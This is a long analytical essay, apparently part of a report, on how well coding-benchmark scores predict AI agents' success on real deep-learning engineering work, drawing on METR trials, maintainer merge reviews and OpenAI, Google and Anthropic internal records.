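The factor also depends on the model. On the refactoring tasks, Scale Labs reports test pass rates between 65% and 75% for most models, while checklist pass rates range from under 35% for weaker models to 55% for stronger ones. Test pass rates therefore overstated the weaker models' work by a factor of about two and the strongest models' by about 1.3. A discount calculated from last year's models would probably be too large for this year's. No such factor exists for deep-learning work, where tests are usually less thorough and the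 overstatement could easily be larger.

A newer benchmark makes the maintainers' standard part of the score. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes tasks on which more than 20 open-source maintainers define what they would merge into their own projects, with about 40 hours of work on each task. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an answer that fails any essential requirement scores zero. Cognition reports 81% fewer false passes than on SWE-Bench Pro, but it has an interest in how people measure coding agents because it sells one. For training code, the engineers who maintain a training system could similarly list the faults they would refuse to accept, such as test photographs in the training set.

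### Requests from private codebases

Public benchmarks use open-source projects, but most companies want to know how a model will do on their own code. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes Harvest, a benchmark built from requests that developers at Meta typed to a coding assistant. Each of the 132 tasks gives an agent the developer's exact words and the company's codebase with the accepted change removed. The agent succeeds if its code passes tests that fail without the accepted change.

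The requests are rougher than the issue descriptions in SWE-bench. Some contain unexplained internal names. Others describe a symptom, such as a search filter that has stopped working, and leave the agent to find the cause. *How well do public benchmarks predict AI coding agent performance in production?*, a summary in the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, reports that 48% of the tasks are in Hack, Meta's own programming language, and 19% are in Python, the only language in SWE-bench.

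Jha and colleagues compare only the contents of the two benchmarks. Despite the newsletter's title, neither it nor the paper compares models' scores on Harvest with their scores on a public benchmark. Still, the Harvest scores are clearly lower. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 58.2% of the Harvest tasks, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 57.1%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 42.9%. Scale Labs notes that leading models of that generation had reported scores above 80% on SWE-bench.

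Success on everyday requests is probably lower than on Harvest. The researchers started with tens of thousands of code changes and removed requests that no test could check, requests that took more than one message, and work that never led to an accepted change. They acknowledge that this favours clearer tasks. A similar filter at the factory would remove many of the hardest deep-learning jobs. For example, if an engineer asks why accuracy has stopped improving at 91%, there is usually no test that fails before the answer and passes after it.

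*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents 242 public tasks drawn from records of developers working with coding agents. Each task covers a whole piece of work, which may span several sessions. Across these and a second set from company records, 88% of the tasks depend on something the developer added or changed after the first message. The tested agent gets all the final requirements at once, which is easier than working them out with the developer. Even so, the best of 12 combinations of model and scaffold succeeded on only 39.3% of tasks, and in 23% of cases the same combination passed a task in some of its three runs but not others.

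Deep-learning projects would lose even more in such a rewriting, because engineers often learn what to ask for from the results of a training run. The description of the finished work would include lessons that took several days of training to learn.

An agent's tools also affect the result. On Harvest, Meta developers' notes about the codebase raised the success rate by 6.4 points in a basic scaffold but didn't help in one with about three times as many tools. The 6.4-point gain is larger than the gap between the top three models, but less than half the gap between the best and the worst. The factory's engineers could expect a similar gain from writing down which checks to run before a long training job, if their scaffold doesn't already provide those checks.

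### Do better scores go with more usable work?

*RealHumanEval* (Mozannar and colleagues, 2024) measured the productivity of 243 programmers working with seven language models of different benchmark strength. Programmers were more productive with higher-scoring models, but the differences in productivity were not proportional to the differences in score. Programmers' preferences for a model's help did not match how well they performed with it.

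*Copilot Arena* (2025), by Chi and colleagues, measured only preference. It showed programmers suggestions from two models in their own code editor and recorded which they chose. The resulting ranking of ten models, based on more than 11,000 choices, differed from those of existing benchmarks. Given the earlier finding, this is better evidence about what programmers like than about what helps them. Preference would be an even worse guide for code that trains models, where a suggestion with a fault that raises no error can look as good as a correct one. Both studies also covered short exchanges with models that are now obsolete.

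In its maintainer study, METR made an indirect comparison by calculating each model's 50% time horizon on SWE-bench Verified twice, counting a patch as a success first if it passed the tests and then if a maintainer would merge it.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
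| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes first by both measures, but GPT-5 drops from second place to a tie for last. The rank correlation between the two horizons is about 0.46, which is weak evidence either way with only five models. The horizons are rough because most SWE-bench tasks take people similar amounts of time, so METR had to extrapolate. METR firmly concludes only that the tests greatly overstate the horizon.

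Merge rates also seemed to rise 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. METR considers this weak evidence because the difference is no longer statistically significant when the comparison includes only models that led the field at release. The blog Entropic Thoughts fitted several curves to METR's merge rates, found that a constant rate predicted them better than a rising one, and concluded that language models had not improved at programming for over a year.

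Five noisy points can't support that conclusion, because a flat line will often predict them best even when progress is real. Later results also contradict it. On a sample of 30 SWE Atlas refactoring tasks, scores for the Claude Opus models rose from under 20% to 45% in eight months, and Scale Labs reports steady gains on both the tests and the checklists.

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro finished within about a point of each other on Harvest, but scored 38%, 32% and 24% on SWE Atlas, where all three used the same scaffold. About ten of the 14 points between GPT-5.4 and Gemini come from the questions about code, many of which require the agent to run the software and observe its behavior. That skill matters a lot for diagnosing why a network trains badly, so a deep-learning team would have good reason to choose between these three models on something other than Harvest.

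As on the model-training benchmarks, scores separate strong models from weak ones better than they rank the top models. The order of the top models can depend on whether people read the code or only run the tests.

### What happens after a merge

Merge rates in ordinary projects can also mislead. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined coding agents' attempts to make software faster. It found that whether maintainers merged a fix varied with the agent's record in that project and with whether the fix removed or added code. It found no link with the fix's content, tests or speed measurements. A high merge rate may therefore partly reflect trust the agent had already earned. This was less likely to influence METR's maintainers because METR hid who had written each patch. At the factory, an engineer can check an agent's claim to have sped up the data loader by timing it again before accepting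 the change.

Studies of merged code disagree about its quality. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that code from each of five coding agents needed no more maintenance per line than human code. Projects undid changes by OpenAI's Codex half as often as human changes, and changes by Cognition's Devin 1.3 times as often. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) had agents build on earlier code, with less favourable results. The agents tended to solve fewer of the follow-up tasks when an agent, rather than a person, had written the earlier code. The clearest warning sign was a subtle change in the code's behaviour, which ordinary measures of maintainability don't explain well.

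The results may disagree because human review had already removed the worst patches from the merged code but not from the benchmark chains. For training systems, the less favourable result is more relevant, because developers revert a change only when they notice the harm, and a subtle change in how a loss is averaged might go unnoticed for months. A low revert rate would therefore be weak evidence that the changes were harmless. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that it is unclear how often human review misses errors that AI introduces into AI research.

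### Timing developers with and without AI

METR's best-known productivity result, now dated, comes from a trial in the first half of 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). This surprised many people, since leading models could already solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified issues.

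METR's 2025 review helps to explain the slowdown, because its 18 issues came from projects in the trial. METR estimated that the patches, including those that failed the tests, needed an average of 42 minutes of repair. The average task took a maintainer 78 minutes without AI, so a developer who spent more than 36 minutes instructing the agent, waiting for it and reading its code would have finished later than without it. These are rough estimates by people who don't maintain the projects, but they show how a model can pass many tests and still slow its user down.

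METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In a February 2026 update, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (95% confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new developers (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Rising benchmark scores would suggest a change in this direction, but METR considers the data very weak evidence of its size.

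The main difficulty was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI. One said they avoided issues that would take 20 hours alone but two hours with AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective.

Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can greatly change its result. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take two hours without AI and 10% less with it, and two that each take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. AI would reduce the total from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67%. If the developer leaves the two long tasks out of the trial, the measured saving will be 10%.

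Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, also found it hard to report how long a task had taken. Some said the quality of their work differed with and without AI, and one developer completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, and that the true gain was probably larger than its estimates.

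Surveys don't require anyone to work without AI, but they depend on participants' own judgment. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of how much the value of their work increased were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew how much such estimates had differed from measured results.

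Deep-learning engineers could gain more time than the developers in these trials, because they can do other work during a long training run. They could also gain less, because the run takes just as long whoever wrote the code. Timing them would also fail to reveal the most damaging mistakes, because an engineer who accepts training code without noticing the missing loss mask finishes sooner than one who finds and fixes the fault.

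## Success rates on real work inside AI laboratories

AI laboratories use their own models to help build new ones, and they record what staff ask agents to do and how it turns out. The tasks include running training jobs and serving trained models, and the agents work in real codebases for people who need the results. OpenAI and Google published figures from these records in 2026. These figures are the most direct evidence of how often models succeed at deep-learning engineering, though each company chose what to publish and measured success in its own way.

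### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) explains how the company first measured success rates on real work. An AI agent classified the tasks that researchers had given to coding agents and judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, and its trend chart omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

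In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) followed with an updated method and newer results. The main measure is unassisted success, the completion of a delegated task without a person stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the rates for two lengths of task:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
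|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates are far below what METR's measurements would suggest. If success falls with task length as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model with a 27-hour horizon should complete about 90% of three-hour tasks and 82% of six-hour tasks. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported a similar gap, with its models doing worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite, whose tasks are easier to complete and to verify. People disagree about what the gap means.

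Leaving out uncertain outcomes could make the success rates much too high or too low. If the classifier can't judge a quarter of the tasks and finds that 46% of the others succeeded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% (if all the uncertain tasks failed) to about 60% (if they all succeeded). Tasks with a clear outcome probably include many where a program crashed or a test passed, while a request to explain a strange loss curve may never get a definite answer.

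The classifier also can't count a fault that left no trace in the records. If an agent forgot the loss mask and nobody noticed, its task would probably count as a success. This is a smaller problem than on a coding benchmark, because researchers go on to use the code and may discover the fault later. Still, OpenAI's figures are better evidence of how often agents deliver working code than of how often that code is correct.

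In September, OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, agents were completing only about a third of 4–8 hour tasks without help. These results are compatible, since an agent may sometimes complete a three-day task and still fail at most shorter ones. The success rates are more useful than the announcement to an engineer deciding what to delegate.

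### Monitoring a run and serving a model

OpenAI estimated that from 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems. The estimate was only 25% for tasks that involved writing code for inference (running a finished model) and serving.

Task length is unlikely to explain the whole difference. In October, success fell by only 11 points when the estimated human time doubled, so serving tasks would have to be many times longer than monitoring tasks to produce a gap of 54 points. Serving code often has to work with many other programs and handle heavy use, which could make it harder to finish in one go. In RE-Bench, agents in 2024 wrote faster code for a graphics chip than any of the experts who tried, which makes the low success rate on serving tasks surprising, although the RE-Bench problem gave agents a single program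 and a score to improve.

The 79% may be less impressive than it looks. If three quarters of training runs have no problem, an agent that always reports "no problem" will be right 75% of the time. A better measure would be what share of real problems the agent finds, and how soon. Real problems can be hard to detect. Methods that watched the loss and similar metrics detected only two of the 20 silent errors that Jiang and colleagues reproduced.

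A team's overall success rate depends on how much of each kind of work it delegates. If w is the share of monitoring tasks and the rest are serving tasks, then:

overall success = w · 79% + (1 − w) · 25%

| Monitoring tasks | Serving tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% | 52% |
| 20% | 80% | 36% |

At the factory, engineers might delegate mostly monitoring while the network trains and mostly serving code when they install it on the production line. The same agent's success rate would then fall from 68% to 36%. No single benchmark score could predict both figures. Forecasting the agent's overall success rate requires its success rate on each kind of work and an estimate of how much of each the team will delegate.

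The mix of tasks can also change which model does better. Suppose another model succeeds on 65% of monitoring tasks and 40% of serving tasks. Its overall success rate would be lower than the first model's during training (60% against 68%) but higher during installation (45% against 36%).

There is some evidence that agents are also good at finding out why research infrastructure has stopped working. OpenAI reports that several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team ended its sessions. Posts in one of the main technical support channels also declined, and OpenAI doesn't believe the questions moved to another channel run by people.

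This evidence is useful because nobody chose the problems to suit a benchmark. But it mostly covers visible failures, since researchers ask for help when a job crashes or won't start and have no reason to ask about a run that finishes normally with a faulty loss. Fewer questions could also mean that researchers now accept an agent's explanation when a specialist would have found a different cause.

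### Why the rates rose

Unassisted success on 2–4 hour tasks doubled in seven months. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they gave to agents, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the improvement.

The choice of tasks can have a large effect on the overall success rate. Suppose a team gives its agent only serving tasks in March, and by October 39% of its tasks are monitoring. If the agent's success rates stay at 25% on serving and 79% on monitoring, its overall rate rises from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agent. OpenAI's usage shifted somewhat in this direction. Between January and August, agents' output grew in every category of research work, and OpenAI highlights notable increases in technical help and monitoring runs. But that classification counts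 tokens, so it doesn't show how many tasks of each kind there were.

Researchers also began to delegate higher-level and longer tasks as the models improved. This lowers the overall success rate, which can hide real progress. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of monitoring tasks and 15% of serving tasks, and four fifths of its tasks are monitoring. Its overall success rate is 59%. It then improves to 79% and 25%, and its users trust it with more serving tasks, until only a fifth of its tasks are monitoring. Its overall rate falls to 36%, even though it has improved at both kinds of task.

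Grouping tasks by length removes part of this problem, because a shift from one-hour to six-hour tasks no longer affects the comparison. But tasks of the same length can still differ. A three-hour task to convert files and a three-hour task to explain a drop in accuracy are in the same row of OpenAI's table. Nobody outside the company can tell whether, overall, these changes in the tasks made the models' progress look larger or smaller than it was.

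Researchers also used far more computing power to run agents. At list prices, the median researcher's daily use rose from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, while daily use at the 90th percentile rose from more than $7,000 to $23,000. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI lists more activity, more expensive models and changes to the agents' scaffolds among the possible causes of such increases. The Rundown AI reports that over two thirds of researchers had four or more agents working at once at the busiest point of an average day.

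A team with a smaller budget may not match a success rate achieved with this much computing. The factory's engineers could use the same model and succeed less often if they couldn't afford to let it run for hours or start several helpers. When a team tests an agent on its own work, both the success rate and the cost per success are worth recording.

### When a person steps in

A researcher who corrects an agent once and then gets a working program has still received useful help, but the task doesn't count as an unassisted success. If u is the rate of unassisted success and a is the share of successful tasks in which someone intervened, then:

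eventual success = u / (1 − a)

OpenAI found that more than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks in the six months covered by its September report involved at least one intervention, so the eventual success rate was more than twice the unassisted rate. If half of successes still involved an intervention in October, that month's unassisted rate of 35% would correspond to an eventual success rate of 70%, which is much closer to the 82% we would expect from METR's horizon for a six-hour task. The 70% is only an illustration, because the share may have changed and OpenAI updated its method between the two reports.

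A manager needs both rates. The unassisted rate shows how often an agent can finish a job overnight on its own. The eventual rate shows how often the job gets done, but it includes work by the people who helped. Their help could be a single sentence about which dataset to use or the idea that solved the problem. The comparison with METR's tasks is also slightly unfair to the agents, because METR's instructions are complete at the start, whereas a researcher may step in to add a requirement that the first message left out.

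Delegating a task to an agent can be worthwhile even at a low success rate. Suppose a task would take an engineer three hours, and instructing the agent and checking its work takes 20 minutes. At a 46% success rate, delegation saves an average of 0.46 × 180 − 20 = 63 minutes per task, if a failed attempt wastes no further time. If one task in twenty also leaves a silent fault that later takes up two working days, the average saving falls by 48 minutes to 15. The benefit therefore depends more on the rate of silent faults than on a few percentage points of measured success, and OpenAI's success rates are least informative about those faults.

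OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents valuable. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep three months of access to the most advanced agents. But in interviews, researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". According to The Rundown AI, they credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas discussed in the interviews, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

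These complaints are consistent with METR's results, in which models did worst on work that requires judgment. They also point to a problem that success rates don't measure. When an agent produces a plausible but faulty analysis, someone has to spend time finding the mistake, and this takes more time as the agent produces more analyses.

Faster coding didn't lead to a matching rise in experiments either. OpenAI's researchers used about ten times as many tokens as in July and changed far more lines of code, but the number of experiments per researcher levelled off, as Grendel1209 (2026) points out in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a thread of comments on LessWrong. A shortage of chips could explain this, and so could the judgment needed to choose experiments, which agents do less well than writing code.

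### What Google and Anthropic measured

Google released figures about its own engineering with the Gemini 4 Argon model card (the technical description published with a model). *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. A company can truthfully report that AI writes most of its code even when engineers are involved in most changes.

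The remaining 12% at Google is a share of code changes, while OpenAI's 46% is a share of the tasks that researchers delegated, so the 12% is not a success rate and should not be compared with the 46%. Suppose engineers give an agent 100 tasks. It finishes 40 alone and 40 with help, and the engineers abandon the other 20. They also make 220 changes in which they write part of the code themselves. The agent's unassisted success rate is 40% by OpenAI's measure. But only 40 of the 300 finished changes had no human contribution, so people were needed for 87% of them by Google's measure.

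Google's measure also depends on engineers' habits, because an engineer who likes to guide an agent closely adds to the 88% whether or not the agent needed the guidance. OpenAI's measure has the same weakness, but only for tasks that someone had delegated.

Anthropic uses a third measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic estimates that this share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The estimate weights tasks by how long they would take people and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It isn't a success rate either, because a model can lead a task and still need several corrections.

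| Laboratory | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delegated 2–4 hour tasks completed without a person stepping in | 46% |
| Google | Code changes that needed human steering or contribution | 88% |
| Anthropic | Work, weighted by human time, in which Claude did most of the task | 26% |

Readers cannot use this table to rank the three companies' models, because a single company could produce all three figures by using different definitions. A shared definition would help outsiders a good deal. OpenAI has called for laboratories to publish indicators of this kind and hopes its own reports will help the field agree on standards.

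### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used the OpenAI and Google records to attack forecasts based on benchmarks. Ramez Naam is a futurist and novelist who had already given a sceptic's view of self-improving AI in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026). He argues that real work is much messier than the clear-cut tasks that benchmarks favour. He compares the longest tasks that agents complete with 80% success:

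| Benchmark-based horizon | Compared with OpenAI's record | Compared with Google's record |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate matched to the laboratory's own models | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| Original AI 2027 scenario | 111 times as long | 114 times as long |
| Estimate for the best models on 1 September | 133 times as long | 177 times as long |

The first and last rows use estimates instead of METR measurements. Naam converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into the METR horizon expected for that score. For the best models on 1 September, this gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. Dividing that by 133 and 177 gives the horizons he must have used for the laboratories' real work, about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

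OpenAI's published success rates roughly support Naam's figure of 12 minutes for OpenAI. If the midpoints of the two length groups are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the time-horizon formula fits the October rates of 46% and 35% when h is 2.2 hours and β is 0.66. The formula then gives 80% success at about 16 minutes. This is an extrapolation, since 16 minutes is far shorter than any task in either group, and rounding in the two percentages could move the result to anywhere between 12 and 21 minutes.

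The gap between METR's and OpenAI's horizons looks larger at 80% success than at 50%. At 50%, METR's longest measured horizon is 27 hours, about 12 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours. If β is 1, METR's horizon at 80% would be a quarter as long, or 6.75 hours. That is about 25 times the 16 minutes calculated from OpenAI's rates and about 34 times Naam's 12 minutes. The ratio grows because success falls more slowly with task length on OpenAI's tasks than on METR's. Agents do fairly well on some of OpenAI's long tasks and fail at a surprising number of its short ones.

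Naam has a strong point that the 80% figure matters more to a team that needs reliability. An agent that finishes half of its two-hour tasks may still fail 20% of tasks that take a person 15 minutes. METR's formula, with a 27-hour horizon and the slope of 1, would predict failure on only about 1% of those 15-minute tasks.

### Are the benchmark horizons too long?

Naam lists three objections from critics: the ECI may not be the right measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other laboratories, and some of the staff's tasks may be impossible. Each could shrink his ratios, but by very different amounts.

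The first objection is strong against the largest ratios. Naam's estimate of 26.7 hours at 80% success implies a horizon of about 107 hours at 50%, again assuming a slope of 1. Kinniment and colleagues published results from METR's new tasks one day before Naam's post, and the longest 50% horizon for a public model was then 27 hours. Naam's estimate is therefore about four times as long as METR's measurement. Correcting for this lowers the ratio for OpenAI from 133 to about 34, close to Naam's ratio of 33 for matched models.

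This error comes from converting index scores to hours. Ho and colleagues found that capability predicts time horizons well among the models they had data for, but extending a straight line to much stronger models can produce badly wrong forecasts. The 33-fold gap is the better figure to quote because it doesn't rely on the largest extrapolation, though it still comes from a conversion.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. OpenAI's figures for March and October support this less clearly than his ratios suggest. The same calculation for March gives horizons of 51 minutes at 50% success and 13 minutes at 80%.

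| Calculated from OpenAI's rates | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months, so growth on real work was only slightly slower than the benchmark trend. The 80% horizon barely grew, but rounding alone could hide anything from a small decline to a doubling. Changes in what researchers delegated make both trends more uncertain.

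OpenAI's record is therefore fairly encouraging for the benchmark trend as a guide to what agents can sometimes do, but discouraging for anyone waiting for agents that rarely fail.

### Tasks that nobody could complete

METR's first human times came from people who had completed the tasks, so those tasks were possible. Researchers in a laboratory can ask an agent to do things that even a skilled person couldn't. At the factory, an engineer might tell an agent to reach 97% accuracy when a tenth of the training photographs have the wrong label, or to fix a bug in a file that the agent has no permission to change.

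Impossible tasks affect the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. If 25% of all tasks are impossible, no agent can reach 80% success at any length, however good it is. To see how much this could matter, suppose a fixed share of OpenAI's tasks in both length groups was impossible, and apply the time-horizon formula only to the rest:

| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon on the others | 80% horizon on the others | METR's 6.75 hours is longer by a factor of |
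|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes | 25 |
| 15% | 3.5 hours | 34 minutes | 12 |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 78 minutes | 5 |

If 30% of the tasks are impossible, β is 0.94, very close to the slope on METR's tasks. This supports the objection, because impossible tasks would explain why agents seem to fail at so many short tasks. But a mixture of easy and very hard tasks of the same length would also flatten the curve. Even with 30% impossible tasks, METR's horizon would be about five times as long.

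Failures on badly posed tasks are harder to classify. If a researcher forgets to mention which dataset to use and the agent picks the wrong one, the failure is partly the researcher's fault, but an experienced colleague might have asked or known from earlier work. Engineering requests often omit such details, and excluding these failures would make the staff's tasks more like a benchmark, so a prediction of success on real work should include them.

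### Whose hours?

Different ways of measuring task length could explain much of the remaining gap. METR's human times are for newcomers to a codebase, who can take 5 to 18 times as long as the people who regularly work on it. OpenAI's groups use an estimate of how long a person would take. If that person is a researcher who already knows the code, a horizon of 2.2 hours would correspond to 11 to 40 hours for a newcomer, a range that includes METR's 27 hours.

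The gap at 50% success may be mostly a difference in units. The 5-to-18 range is too uncertain to use as a conversion rate, because it comes from very few issues and OpenAI's estimates may be for a less experienced person. Even the top of the range can't explain the whole gap at 80% success, since multiplying 16 minutes by 18 gives less than 5 hours, still short of 6.75.

The factory's engineers know how long a job would take them, but not how long it would take someone new to the work. If they want to predict an agent's success from their own estimates, OpenAI's table is probably a better guide than METR's horizon, even though OpenAI's work differs from the factory's.

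### Differences between laboratories

Some critics think Naam's comparison misses Anthropic's lead. He uses little data from Anthropic because, he complains, the company hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. METR examined Anthropic's progress and judged that AI had probably sped it up, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another running thread on LessWrong, gives a reason to keep the companies apart. In a comment from November 2026, the writer points out that OpenAI's scores on the ECI began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic has since taken the lead. A line through the best models in the world thus follows different companies at different times. Comparing that line with the work of OpenAI's staff, as the 133-fold ratio does, mixes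 the gap between benchmarks and real work with the gap between two companies.

The matched comparison avoids this, and a 33-fold gap remains. Anthropic's lead would have to be enormous for such a gap to disappear there. Grendel1209 doubts that it is, arguing that GPT-6.2 isn't far behind Claude Opus 5.5. If agents had made Anthropic's research twice as fast, Grendel1209 argues, OpenAI should have seen a large effect too, unless the two companies work in very different ways. This is a reasonable argument about the models, but the companies could differ in what they delegate, how well their scaffolds suit their code, and how many chips each researcher can use. Any of these differences might make a model that leads at one company do less well at another.

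The records can't show whether benchmarks rank models correctly, because none of the published figures compares two models on the same stream of work. They are consistent with the broad trend, since newer models have higher benchmark scores and OpenAI's agents succeeded more often in October than in March.

A laboratory could make that comparison by randomly assigning each of its researchers' tasks to one of two models, without telling the researchers which. It would need about 1,600 tasks for each model to reliably detect a difference between success rates of 46% and 51%. A large laboratory with hundreds of researchers running several agents a day could collect that many tasks within weeks. A factory team that delegates ten such tasks a week would need about six years.

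## Surveys, interviews and case reports from practitioners

OpenAI's records cover only the tasks that its researchers delegated. Researchers have to be asked which tasks they keep for themselves, and why. Anthropic has asked its staff several times since 2025 and published the answers, though it sells the models they were judging. METR also interviewed Anthropic's staff in 2026 while investigating how much AI speeds up the company's research.

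### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about 15 staff and reviewing internal benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted free tokens but no payment. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR didn't try the unreleased models itself.

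Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

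METR measured the speed-up largely with benchmarks, so its estimate can't show that benchmarks track real work, but it is relevant to whether AI helps the people who build models. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, which would mean that AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times what it was. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, but thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. One researcher said the biggest of these was probably hiring.

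Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic says it redacted this information because other developers could use it to go faster.

An employer with a stake in the results doesn't always exaggerate them. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the company's July models had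 already crossed its early-warning threshold. Anthropic therefore had a reason to prefer a low number in August, though it was also preparing to sell shares, which favored a high one.

### Failing often and still going faster

METR found that AI alone can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. At OpenAI, agents failed to finish more than half of their 2–4 hour tasks without help. A laboratory could still double its pace with assistants like these, although that may seem odd.

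One researcher's account to METR goes a long way towards explaining it. People used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and with AI they try far more of them. A failed attempt costs little if someone can recognise it quickly and throw it away. Let T be the time an engineer needs to write an experiment by hand, c the engineer's time to instruct the agent and check one attempt, and p the chance that an attempt works. The agent needs 1/p attempts on average, so:

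speed-up = T / (c/p) = p·T / c

*How Anthropic is using Claude Code* reports that for the company's RL Engineering team, autonomous tasks succeed on the first attempt about a third of the time. For an experiment that takes 12 hours to write by hand, that gives:

| Engineer's time per attempt | Engineer's time per working experiment | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1.5 hours | 8 times |
| 2 hours | 6 hours | 2 times |
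| 4 hours | 12 hours | none |

Every row has the same success rate, but the time needed to tell a good attempt from a bad one differs. No coding benchmark measures that time. The formula assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success and that the engineer recognises every failure. But agents often fail the same task repeatedly, and when a fault is silent, the engineer misses it and keeps the result.

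Writing experiments eight times as fast doesn't make the company eight times as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling to the help each researcher must be getting. She didn't work on METR's assessment or see the redacted parts. Models improve through more training compute and through better methods. If compute supplied a share s of the earlier progress and hasn't sped up, methods must now improve k times as fast, where

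s + (1 − s)·k = 2

k is 2.5 when s is a third and 3 when s is a half, which matches the range Cotra considers reasonable. She widens the range to between 2 and 3 because AI may not have caused the whole speed-up. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has sped up, labour has to rise by a factor of k², which is between four and nine. Cotra settles on roughly ten because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

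This agrees well with informal Slack polls, answered with emoji, in which staff estimated that the best internal model sped up their own work by about 12 times on average. I would not rely on the agreement, though.

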